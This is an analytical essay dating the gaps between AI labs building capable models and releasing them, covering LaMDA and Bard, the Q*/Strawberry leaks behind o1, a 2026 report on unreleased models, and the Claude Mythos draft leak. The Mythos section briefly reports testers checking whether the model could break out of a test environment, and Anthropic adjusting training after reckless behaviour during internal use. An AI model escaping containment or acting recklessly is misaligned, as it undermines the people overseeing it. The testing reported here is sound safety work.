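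Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. His mistake about sentience matters little for dating the capability, because he let outsiders read a conversation with LaMDA that Google had not selected. Google's complaint about confidentiality is good evidence that the conversation was genuine. Lemoine had selected it to support his case, so readers could see how fluent LaMDA was but not how often it made things up.

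Lemoine also told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, but decided against it when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. He is the only source for this claim. Google did announce AI Test Kitchen, an app with a few LaMDA demos, at that conference. Lemoine may be describing a larger release that Google scaled back, or he may have misunderstood how much Google meant to release.

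Google began rolling out the app on 25 August 2022, to small groups of Americans who had asked for access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). When it reached New Zealand that October, Google (2022) told users that the demos "aren't finished products". One of the three demos described an imaginary place, another broke a goal such as planting a garden into smaller tasks, and the third chatted about dogs and returned to that subject whatever the user typed. Google therefore limited both who could use LaMDA and what they could do with it. Some members of the public had used LaMDA three months before ChatGPT came out, but the demos gave them no way to test it on other tasks, such as explaining a tax form.

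### From ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. About two weeks later, employees at a Google all-staff meeting asked whether the company had missed its chance. All the published accounts of the meeting come from a single report by the broadcaster CNBC. *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, in The Independent, reports that Pichai and Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because wrong answers from a chatbot could damage the company's reputation. Dean added that Google wanted to put its language models into more prominent products. Until then it had used them "under the covers", for instance to help its search engine recognise when someone might need personal help. He also conceded that chatbots met a real need, according to 9to5Google (2022).

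Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, less than two months after telling staff it would be careful and a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Both companies' first demonstrations contained factual errors. According to Mollman (2023), the demo demoralised Google's staff, who pressed Pichai about it at another meeting on 2 March. Bard opened to users on 21 March.

| Starting point | Date | Time until Bard opened |
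|---|---|---|
| Google publishes the Meena paper | 28 January 2020 | Nearly 38 months |
| Pichai unveils LaMDA | 18 May 2021 | 22 months |
| Google starts rolling out AI Test Kitchen | 25 August 2022 | Nearly 7 months |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 111 days |
| Google announces Bard | 6 February 2023 | 6 weeks |

The best estimate of how long Google held LaMDA before release is the 22 months from its unveiling to Bard's launch in March 2023, though that is slightly too short. At launch, Google admitted people from a waiting list, and only in the United States and Britain. It dropped the list on 10 May 2023, almost exactly two years after the unveiling. By then Bard ran on a newer model, PaLM 2, so LaMDA itself never reached general availability. People who say that Google held back its chatbot for three years are counting from Meena, a much smaller and weaker model than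 LaMDA. The 111 days from ChatGPT's release to Bard's launch measure how fast Google reacted to a rival.

### Why Google waited

Google's fear for its reputation is the best-supported explanation. Pichai and Dean gave it to their own employees at a meeting not meant for the public. Nemade gives it too, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Kantrowitz's October 2023 introduction to an interview with him. He blames public relations and the memory of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler. Google had also had its own embarrassments. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, said Google had fired her in a dispute over a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough.

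Google's official reason for turning down Meena in 2020 was its AI principles, and Nemade's memory agrees with what Google published at the time. But the principle that AI should be "built and tested for safety" does not specify how safe a system must be before release, so it left the timing to the judgement of Google's leaders. They released Bard three years later without abandoning the principle.

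The evidence that concern about search advertising delayed LaMDA is weaker. Advertising beside search results brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, and people rarely click on an advertisement once a chatbot has answered their question. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, a column from December 2022, made this argument, and unnamed insiders told the Journal that executives worried about the search business. According to ITC.ua, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who worked at Google until January 2022 and now runs Microsoft's AI division, has said that opinion inside Google was split in half, with one side concerned about safety and search. No document or named executive confirms that advertising delayed LaMDA. A company would be reluctant to put such a reason in writing, so the lack of a document is weak evidence either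 way.

Google prefers to stress reliability. Its spokesman told the Journal there is a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day. The LaMDA paper backs him up, since sources did not support more than a quarter of the model's factual replies. People who had used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. This was a serious fault for a company whose main product is a search engine.

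Unreliable answers were still a serious fault when Bard opened. In April 2023 Pichai told an interviewer that nobody in the field had solved hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up (Murray 2023). This problem can explain why Google hesitated, but something else must explain why it went ahead in February. By then ChatGPT had shown that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes and had made waiting more dangerous for Google. The company came close to admitting this when it told the Journal that, given so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect.

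Nemade is convinced that Google would have kept the technology to itself without pressure from OpenAI. Pichai disagrees, and said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. AI Test Kitchen gives his account some support, because it gave people outside Google some access to the model. But Google had been turning down requests for a wider release since 2020, and its executives were still urging caution in December 2022, so Nemade's guess is more likely to be right.

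### Did Google have ChatGPT first?

Kantrowitz writes that before ChatGPT's release Google had an "equal — and perhaps better" version working internally. Suleyman put it more strongly on a podcast in 2025, saying that "LaMDA was genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT", ITPro reported. Pichai has come to much the same view, and in April 2026 he described the system Lemoine had talked to as an early version of a chatbot like ChatGPT, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*.

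LaMDA was comparable to ChatGPT in conversation. By January 2022 it could talk sensibly about almost any subject, take on a role and look up facts. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it could not search the internet and had no information about events after 2021.

Conversation wasn't ChatGPT's main appeal. In its first week, people had it write recipes, review computer code and argue about politics. The LaMDA researchers had trained their model to be sensible, specific, interesting, safe and well sourced, and tested it for those qualities. They published no results on writing code or following long instructions. Nemade's list of possible products included video game characters and a bot that would phone you to get you out of an awkward situation. Character, the company De Freitas and Shazeer founded, also sold conversation, including role-play with characters such as Socrates, where getting a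 date wrong does little harm. The people closest to LaMDA seem to have valued it most as company. It may also have been a good general assistant, but Google didn't let enough people try it to find out.

Nobody has published a direct comparison of LaMDA and ChatGPT. The closest available test is Bard, which did not look like a superior product that Google had been holding back. The test is slightly unfair because Bard first ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA that was cheaper to serve. Still, if Google had had a better chatbot than ChatGPT ready to release, it would hardly have needed almost four months to respond, or replaced Bard's model within weeks of opening it to the public.

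The claim also compares Google's unreleased model with OpenAI's released one. OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model of its own, GPT-4, which it had finished pretraining in August 2022. Google had a capable chatbot well before the public could use one from OpenAI, but that does not show that Google's internal models were ahead of OpenAI's by the end of 2022.

The former employees who say otherwise knew LaMDA firsthand, but at different times. Nemade stopped working on the chatbot in 2020, and his name is on the Meena paper but not the LaMDA paper. He is a much better witness to the early refusals than to how LaMDA compared with ChatGPT two years later. Lemoine used LaMDA until June 2022, so he no longer had access to it when he told TheWrap, about a week after ChatGPT's release, that LaMDA would "smoke ChatGPT". De Freitas and Shazeer would be the best witnesses, but they declined to talk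 to the Journal, which relied on people who had heard them complain. By then they were running a company that benefited from the story that Google had been too timid to use their work. Google later paid a reported $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back, which suggests that it regretted losing him but not that LaMDA was ready in 2021.

Suleyman's later account also exaggerates how many people at Google had tried LaMDA. He recalled in 2025 that "everyone at Google had seen it and tried it", but in June 2022 Google put the number at hundreds of researchers and engineers, in a company with well over 100,000 employees. Suleyman now works for one of Google's main competitors, and he may simply have been thinking of the people he knew.

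Former employees and Google's leaders agree that Google had the technology first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both gain from it. The former employees get credit for building the technology, and Google looks careful instead of slow. In The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), Pichai argues that the company had not missed the chatbot wave and had chosen not to go first. The papers are better evidence than these recollections because they include poor scores as well as good ones and were published when Google did not yet have to explain falling behind.

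## Press reports from unnamed insiders: Q*, Strawberry and o1

In November 2023 the press reported that OpenAI had a new model that was surprisingly good at mathematics. Google had published test scores and sample conversations for Meena and LaMDA, but OpenAI had published nothing about this model, so readers had to trust unnamed insiders. Ten months later OpenAI released o1, which seems to have come out of this work. Readers can now check most of the insiders' specific claims.

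### Two reports in one day

On 16 November 2023, Altman said at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in San Francisco that four times in OpenAI's history, most recently in the previous couple of weeks, he had been in the room when "we sort of push the veil of ignorance back". He gave no details. The board dismissed him the next day and agreed to take him back four days after that.

On 22 November, Reuters and the news site The Information both reported on an OpenAI project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). Reuters, whose article TechCentral reprinted, relied mainly on two people. They said several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of them said Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems. The problems were only at the level of school pupils, but the results had made researchers very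 optimistic. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff said to have written it did not reply to its questions. It also could not verify what Q* could do.

The Information did not report on the letter but gave more details about the work. According to a summary of its article by The Decoder, an AI news site, researchers Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had built Q* on earlier work by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and a demonstration had been circulating within the company for several weeks. In a newsletter the following week, The Information called its own article "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters' and said the breakthrough was that Q* could solve maths problems it hadn't seen before.

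OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters. When an interviewer asked Altman about Q* after his return, he said, "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak", according to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?*. By calling the story a leak, he came close to confirming that the project existed, though not that it was important. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to The Atlantic that OpenAI was working on it and had applied it to maths, but they doubted it was a breakthrough worth fearing.

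Altman may have been thinking of Q* at the summit. The timing fits a demonstration that had been circulating for several weeks, but he has not said so, and a chief executive has reasons to hint at discoveries whether or not he has one in mind. The Decoder also connected his remark with a mid-September post by Jimmy Apples, a pseudonymous account known for OpenAI leaks, which claimed that "AGI has been achieved internally". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that outdo people at most economically valuable work. The dates don't match, since the post came two months before the summit and Altman spoke of the last couple of weeks. In early November he had also said that language models still needed another breakthrough to reach AGI.

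### The clue already in print

School-level maths alone would hardly have excited OpenAI's researchers, because in March 2023 the company had already reported that GPT-4 answered 92% of a standard set of grade-school word problems correctly, after training on similar ones. The Information's version, in which the new model solved unfamiliar problems, makes more sense. A model that has seen many problems of one kind may get the next one right by imitation, so success on unfamiliar problems is better evidence that it can reason.

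OpenAI had also published a substantial clue in a May 2023 paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Its researchers had people mark each step of a model's worked solutions as right or wrong, then trained a second model on those marks to grade solutions. This is called process supervision, and the usual alternative is to mark only the final answer. The researchers had a version of GPT-4 write well over a thousand solutions to each problem and used the grader to pick one. On a sample of high-school competition problems, the chosen solution was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% when the grader was trained on final answers alone.

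That is harder maths than anything in the leaks. *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, based its account on OpenAI's published maths papers rather than on the project's name. Readers of the May paper already knew that OpenAI could get good mathematics out of a language model by using a lot of computing power on each answer. The leaks added that people inside the company thought they had recently found something better.

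### The letter and the dismissal

The letter was the most dramatic part of the story and has held up worst. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received the letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'*, a blog post from the time, noted that this was one source against Reuters' two. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger that the directors had received no letter and that it was not clear anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

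Counting sources does little to resolve the disagreement, because the people on each side may have known different things. Someone close to the directors would know what reached them, while a researcher might know that colleagues had drafted a letter and assume they had sent it.

Reuters' best support was an internal message from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. One source said that in it OpenAI had acknowledged Q* and a letter to the board. A company spokesman said that Murati had only alerted staff to certain news stories, without commenting on whether they were accurate. Both accounts could describe the same message. If Murati wrote that reporters were about to publish a story about Q* and the letter, an anxious employee could easily have read that as confirmation. Other outlets dropped this ambiguity when they retold the story. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly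 warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, left out the spokesman's explanation and wrote that the letter "was sent by the board", although Reuters' source had described a letter sent to the board.

Reuters' sources had called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances behind Altman's dismissal. Fairly good evidence about those grievances emerged later, and Q* does not appear in it. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

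Readers had some reason to be wary of that summary, since OpenAI commissioned the review and published the summary while announcing Altman's return to the board. Some of the directors who had dismissed him did not accept its account. They argued in 2024 that safety concerns had made his removal necessary, and the new board responded by citing the review again, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

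Several of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former director, said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Altman told the court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

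Sutskever's deposition of October 2025 helps to explain why the former directors and the law firm could disagree about safety. His 52-page memo accused Altman, among other things, of misleading Murati about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, an improved GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Safety was therefore one subject on which the directors thought Altman had been dishonest, but the model was a product OpenAI was about to sell, not a secret breakthrough. Sutskever admitted that he had known about the matter only second-hand, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

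Q* probably had little or nothing to do with the dismissal. Pachocki and Sidor, who had built it, resigned after the board removed Altman and came back with him, which would be odd if they thought he was handling their discovery recklessly. The letter is harder to rule out, because The Information reported again in 2024 that Q* had alarmed safety researchers. But no copy has surfaced in three years, despite a long internal review and a trial that made many of the company's private messages public.

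### Strawberry

Little more came out about the project for several months. In July 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* drew on more than recollections: the agency had seen an internal OpenAI document in May and had a source who could explain it. Strawberry was the new name for Q*, and how it worked was a closely guarded secret even inside OpenAI. Noam Brown, who worked on it, later said that the team had picked a random word as the name.

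According to the document, OpenAI wanted its Strawberry models to plan ahead and browse the web on their own to carry out what the company called "deep research". They would work with a "CUA", or computer-using agent, which could act on what they found. OpenAI also planned to test how well the models did the work of software and machine learning engineers. Reuters could not tell how old the document was or how close Strawberry was to release.

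The agency's sources also said that Strawberry was a special kind of post-training. One person compared it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a technique that Stanford researchers had published in 2022. In that technique, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. People therefore do not have to write the reasoning that the model trains on.

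Two people told Reuters that earlier in 2024 they had watched what OpenAI staff called Q* demos, in which the model answered science and maths questions that no commercially available model could handle. Four others had heard OpenAI tell developers and other outside parties that it was close to releasing much better reasoning. When Reuters asked about Strawberry, an OpenAI spokesperson said only that the company wanted its models to understand the world more as people do, and that research into new capabilities was common in the industry.

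In late August, The Information reported that OpenAI had shown Strawberry to American national security officials that summer, and that researchers hoped to launch it in a chatbot as soon as the autumn. The chatbot would use a distillation, a smaller and cheaper model that learns from a larger one. According to the report, OpenAI was using the larger Strawberry to write training data for its next big language model, code-named Orion. On 10 September, The Information reported that the launch was about two weeks away. OpenAI released o1 two days later, on 12 September 2024.

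### What o1 turned out to be

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Earlier chatbots could also write out their steps when asked, but they had mostly learned to do so by imitating human writing. The rewards in o1's training made it better at using its written steps, though OpenAI has not published exactly what it rewarded.

Three of the researchers explained the idea in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast recorded soon after the release. Brown gave Sudoku as an example of a problem where more thinking time helps. The grid can be filled in many ways, but a correct solution is easy to recognise, so someone with enough time will eventually find it. More time does not help a person who has forgotten the capital of Bhutan. Brown, who had earlier built poker programs,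 pointed out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, took about 30 seconds over each move and was noticeably worse than top players if it had to move at once. But AlphaGo's method of searching through possible moves suited Go and would not work for poker. Brown said that o1's way of thinking for longer works in many different fields.

Lightman had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve models' maths, partly with systems built for the purpose. He said he became convinced when a model trained with the new method beat them all on maths tests. He then read its working and found that when it got stuck, it would write things like "Wait, this is wrong. Let me take a step back". He had been waiting a long time to see a model do this, and had doubted that a model that simply predicts the next word ever would.

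The improvement in mathematics was large. On a 15-question exam used to select competitors for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI reported that o1 got 74% of the answers right with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's best general model until then. Results were less consistent elsewhere. Lightman said that in a programming olympiad the model got half credit on a problem that most human contestants had done badly on, but made little progress on one they had found easy. The researchers also said o1 was better at maths than at writing essays.

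At launch, OpenAI published the full o1's score of 74%, but it released only o1-preview, an early version that scored about 45% on the same exam, and a smaller model called o1-mini. The full model followed 12 weeks later, on 5 December.

### Dating the work and the wait

The wait from the reports of 22 November 2023 to the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 was 295 days, or a little under ten months, which agrees with the figure Buck and Anders give. Counting to the release of the full o1 instead makes it about twelve and a half months. The November reports are a reasonable starting point because, unlike the rumours about GPT-4, they gave a name and a specific ability. This made it possible for anyone to ask OpenAI about Q*, as reporters did.

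This count assumes that Q* and o1 were one line of work. The July report is direct evidence for this, but it comes from unnamed people. The list of contributors that OpenAI published when it released o1 is better evidence. It includes Pachocki and Sidor among the leaders, and Sutskever among 21 "foundational contributors", although he had left the company that May. The Information had connected the same three people with Q* in November 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* has ten authors, and four of them, including Lightman, are also on OpenAI's list.

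The start date of the work is less certain. The Decoder, again drawing on The Information, reported that Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to give a language model more time and computing power for each answer. A member of the o1 team told an OpenAI forum audience that they had joined in 2021 to work on reasoning and had contributed some of the early ingredients. This account supports the date but does not confirm the name GPT-Zero. Brown said that the work took years and that much of the research had failed.

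The quiet period starts with a working model rather than a research programme, so it began at the moment Lightman described, not in 2021. Lightman did not date that moment, but Brown thought he himself had become convinced at about the same time, and Brown joined OpenAI only in the middle of 2023. That puts the moment between then and the early 2024 demos. If it was the breakthrough behind the November reports, it came in the summer or autumn of 2023, and the quiet period lasted a few months at most. The report of a demo that had been circulating for several weeks suggests the later end of that range.

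The public learned of Q* soon after it worked, but waited much longer to use anything based on it. For most of that wait, OpenAI did not have o1 ready to sell. The model in the November reports apparently needed vast computing resources to do school maths, whereas the released model could answer any subscriber within a few minutes. The early 2024 demos are a better guide to how long OpenAI was ahead of the market. If the two people who saw them described them correctly, OpenAI had reasoning capabilities it wasn't yet selling at least two months before the release, and perhaps eight.

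### Scoring the leaks

| Claim | Reported by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has a model that solves maths problems it has not seen before | The Information, November 2023 | Borne out |
| Pachocki and Sidor built it on Sutskever's work | The Information, as told by The Decoder | Largely borne out by the o1 credits |
| Researchers warned the board about it in a letter | Reuters, in TechCentral | Never settled, and no copy has surfaced |
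| The discovery contributed to Altman's dismissal | Reuters, in TechCentral | Probably wrong |
| OpenAI has achieved AGI | Jimmy Apples, in The Decoder | Wrong |
| Strawberry is Q* under a new name | Reuters, July 2024 | Very likely right |
| Strawberry models will do "deep research" on the web | Reuters, July 2024 | Borne out in February 2025 |
| A chatbot version could launch as soon as the autumn | The Information, August 2024 | Borne out, slightly early |
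| Strawberry writes training data for Orion | The Information, August 2024 | Never settled |

The "deep research" plan is the most impressive detail in these press reports, because Reuters published the names of two OpenAI systems about half a year before their release. In January 2025 OpenAI released an agent that operates a web browser, and called the model behind it Computer-Using Agent. In February it released a research tool called deep research, which ran on a version of o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI also released Orion that month, as GPT-4.5, but has not said whether Strawberry generated any of its training data.

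Reuters was right about the document it had seen, but its account of the letter, which it had not seen, remains unconfirmed. The most useful question to ask about any such report is probably whether the reporter saw the document. A reporter who has read a plan can get the product's name right without understanding the technology, while one who has only heard about a letter depends on the source's memory and on what the source's colleagues said.

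The insiders were reliable about whether a project existed, who was working on it and when it might launch, which are things an employee can see. They were much less reliable about what Q* meant. In November 2023 some staff thought it might be the start of AGI, while others just as close to the project were unimpressed. Neither group could have known which view was right. The optimists were right that the method was important, since every leading AI company now trains its models to reason this way. But o1 itself was good at maths with uneven results, and its release did not threaten anyone's existence.

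The score probably overstates how accurate leaks are in general. People went back to the Q* reports because the project led to a famous product. If OpenAI had dropped the project, nobody could have checked the names, dates or maths against a release, and the story would be remembered mainly for a frightening letter.

### More than two dozen sources in 2026

On 24 November 2026, almost exactly three years after the Q* reports, Mills reported in Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers and that both companies were struggling to make the models safe enough for the public.

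The sources described an argument about what to do next. Some wanted to deploy future frontier models only internally, perhaps selling products built on them for science or business. Others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Some believed the safety problems could be fixed. Several employees feared their executives would put profit first, or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

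Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied having stronger models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. This is the most useful detail in either reply because it is specific and attributed to the company. Because the delay came before the model was trained, it would not show up in any measure of how long a finished model was held back.

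There is other evidence that the models exist. In early September, Altman had said on the record that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", in an interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He was talking partly about Astra, which was then days from release and is now publicly available. Unreleased models had also produced mathematical proofs that outsiders could examine. The November report's claim that the models exist is therefore about as well supported as a leak can be.

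The report offers much less evidence about the size of the gap. Mills named no unreleased model, gave no test scores, and did not say when either company had finished training its strongest model. Readers cannot tell how many of the sources had used the models themselves, how many worked at each company, or how many were outsiders repeating what friends had told them. "Far more powerful" might describe a large step in every field, or only in mathematics and hacking, with a small one in everything else. Anthropic's description of Model 2 in August, the only one from a company in the preceding months, was more modest. The breakthroughs could have come since then, or the sources may have been comparing their best model with a public one whose safeguards widen the gap.

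Two dozen sources are much better than two, but they are not two dozen independent observations, because people who work in the same building see the same demonstrations and talk to each other about them. They may also share a bias. Employees who want the company to stop have a reason to describe its models as frighteningly strong, and so do those who are proud of the models or own shares in Anthropic, which had gone public only five days earlier. This makes their claims harder to check than in most disputes, where sources have opposing interests and a reporter can test one side's account against the other's.

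As in 2023, the headline went further than the reporting. It described models "too powerful to ever release", but the employees in the article doubted that anyone could release them safely and disagreed about whether this would change. The article also said that the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. Executives have yet to decide whether they will ever sell these models, and the Q* sources predicted such decisions poorly until the launch was weeks away.

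The article also gives outsiders no way to measure the delay before release. Q* had a name, a reported ability and three researchers linked to it, so outsiders could recognise it when it was released under another name. If OpenAI or Anthropic releases a much stronger model next spring, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it is one that Mills' sources feared or a newer model that made that one obsolete.

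## Accidental exposure: Claude Mythos and models found before launch

The employees who talked to Mills in November 2026 described powerful models but didn't name any. In March of that year, reporters had learned Claude Mythos's name, reported abilities and release plan without an insider, because Anthropic had left draft announcements of the model where anyone could read them. Together with documents the company published later, the drafts make this the easiest case to put dates on.

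### From first use to general sale

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It had let staff use snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. This time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company first held a 24-hour review, during which it kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code. Meanwhile, a small group tried the model, and staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick checks. A working version therefore existed at least a day before 24 February, and probably for longer, since Anthropic ordered the review after seeing how much the model had improved in training.

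The public found out on the evening of Thursday 26 March. Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), described the drafts and quoted a company spokesperson confirming that the model existed. Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April, when it published the system card and began a limited release called Project Glasswing. It named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentioned more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

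The model Anthropic released generally on 9 June was Claude Fable 5, not Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, describes them as a new model, so Fable 5 is a successor to Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff start using Mythos Preview; a new safety policy takes effect | 0 |
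| 26 March | Fortune reports the drafts and Anthropic confirms the model | 30 |
| 2 April | Anthropic revises the safety policy | 37 |
| 7 April | System card, risk assessment and limited release | 42 |
| 9 June | General release of Fable 5 | 105 |

The quiet period lasted 30 days, or slightly more if it began with the version the small group tested. The waiting period lasted 75 days if it ended with Fable 5's release, and 63 of those days came after the official announcement.

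Since June, the public has been able to use a model at least as good as Mythos Preview for most work, but not for hacking. Fable 5's safeguards send cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the public gets roughly that model's abilities on such tasks. Mythos 5, the partners' version, is modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

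### How the files became public

Anthropic published its blog with an outside supplier's content management system, which kept all uploaded files in one central store and made each file public unless someone changed a setting. People reading the blog would not have seen unpublished drafts, but Nolan explained in a companion article, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026), that anyone with some technical knowledge could list the store's contents and download the files without logging in.

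Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the documents. Pauwels, whom Fortune had asked to assess the material, counted nearly 3,000 files that Anthropic had not published on its news or research pages. Most were leftovers such as logos and banners. One image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave. A PDF described a retreat at an English country hotel where the heads of large European companies would try out unreleased Claude capabilities. Anthropic closed the store on the Thursday, after Fortune told the company about it.

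Anthropic blamed "human error" and said its own AI tools had played no part. The exposure was much more likely an accident than a publicity stunt. The company was about to present itself as helping to secure the world's software, and a basic security lapse would make that less credible. A stunt also wouldn't have needed to include thousands of old banners or a document about a private retreat.

Nobody has said how long the store was open. Other people may have read the drafts before Paz and Pauwels did, so 26 March is the date of the first public report but not necessarily of the first discovery. The length of the quiet period also depended on when someone happened to look. It would have been 42 days if nobody had looked until mid-April, and might have been much shorter than 30 if someone had looked as soon as Anthropic uploaded the drafts. Nolan expects such finds to become easier because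 AI coding tools can search thousands of public files for revealing names.

### The drafts and the system card

The draft had two versions. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that they differed only in the model's name, which was Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Whoever swapped the names missed a subtitle in the Capybara version, which still stated that Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos. Both versions explained the name as a reference to "the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas". An explanation used for two unrelated names is advertising copy, and the drafts' superlatives deserve the same caution.

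The factual claims in the drafts held up well, however. Anthropic had described a model larger and more expensive than its Opus models, with "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. In the system card, it described "a striking leap" over the same model on many tests. Anthropic had also planned to start with organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own code, which it did through Project Glasswing.

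The boldest claim was that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Much in the system card supports this. Mythos Preview found flaws in operating systems and browsers, and outside testers judged it a significant step up from earlier frontier models. But the testers also found limits that are not mentioned in the published quotations from the drafts. The model failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured test environment with up-to-date software. Some of the practice networks it broke into lacked defences that real ones often have.

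The drafts do little to establish when training ended. Anthropic wrote in them that it had finished training the model, but on 26 March its spokesperson said "We're developing a general purpose model". The company also adjusted the training several times in response to bad behaviour, including behaviour it had seen during internal use. Anthropic may have meant only pretraining, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or it may have been describing the situation as it would be on launch day. Nolan reported that the draft page included a publication date, but not what the date was.

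The drafts differ most from the system card on why Anthropic was not selling the model more widely. The card explains the decision largely by the model's hacking skills and does not mention cost as a reason. In the drafts, Anthropic also stressed the security risk, but added that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that it wanted to make the model much more efficient before any general release. Both reasons can be true, but people who read only the card would have thought that danger was the only reason they couldn't use the model. The remark about cost is among the more credible parts of the drafts, because Anthropic had no need to invent a high cost, which does little to sell a product.

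### What the leak changed

Anthropic's spokesperson said on 26 March that early customers were already testing the model, and on 7 April the company wrote that many partners had been using it "for several weeks". This suggests that they started by about mid-March, before the leak. According to the system card, outside pilot users had also received some earlier versions, which Anthropic trained before it found its most effective remedies for reckless behaviour.

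Anthropic was also already preparing an announcement. If it had always planned to make it on 7 April, the public learned about Mythos 12 days early because of the leak. The company may instead have moved the launch forward or delayed it in response, but there is no evidence of either. Twelve days is a short time, but it gave people responsible for vulnerable computer networks useful warning that much better hacking tools were coming.

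For GPT-4 and the first Claude, outsiders had to rely on the companies' later explanations of why they had been cautious. The leaked Mythos drafts are stronger evidence. They show that Anthropic planned a slow release, with a head start for defenders, before the public knew there was any reason for caution, so it did not make up that explanation afterwards.

Anthropic's caution may still have been self-interested. It wrote the drafts for publication, and a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's ability. The Decoder noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to go public later in the year and would probably time the release of their strongest models to suit those plans. The drafts are authentic and unpolished, but they were still marketing documents. They are good evidence of what Anthropic intended, but weaker evidence of how far ahead the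 model was.

### The February risk report

Anthropic had a more formal way of telling the public about its internal models, but Mythos did not appear there. On 24 February, the day staff began using the model, the company put into effect version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first risk report under those rules is dated only by month, but readers understood that Anthropic had released it with the policy.

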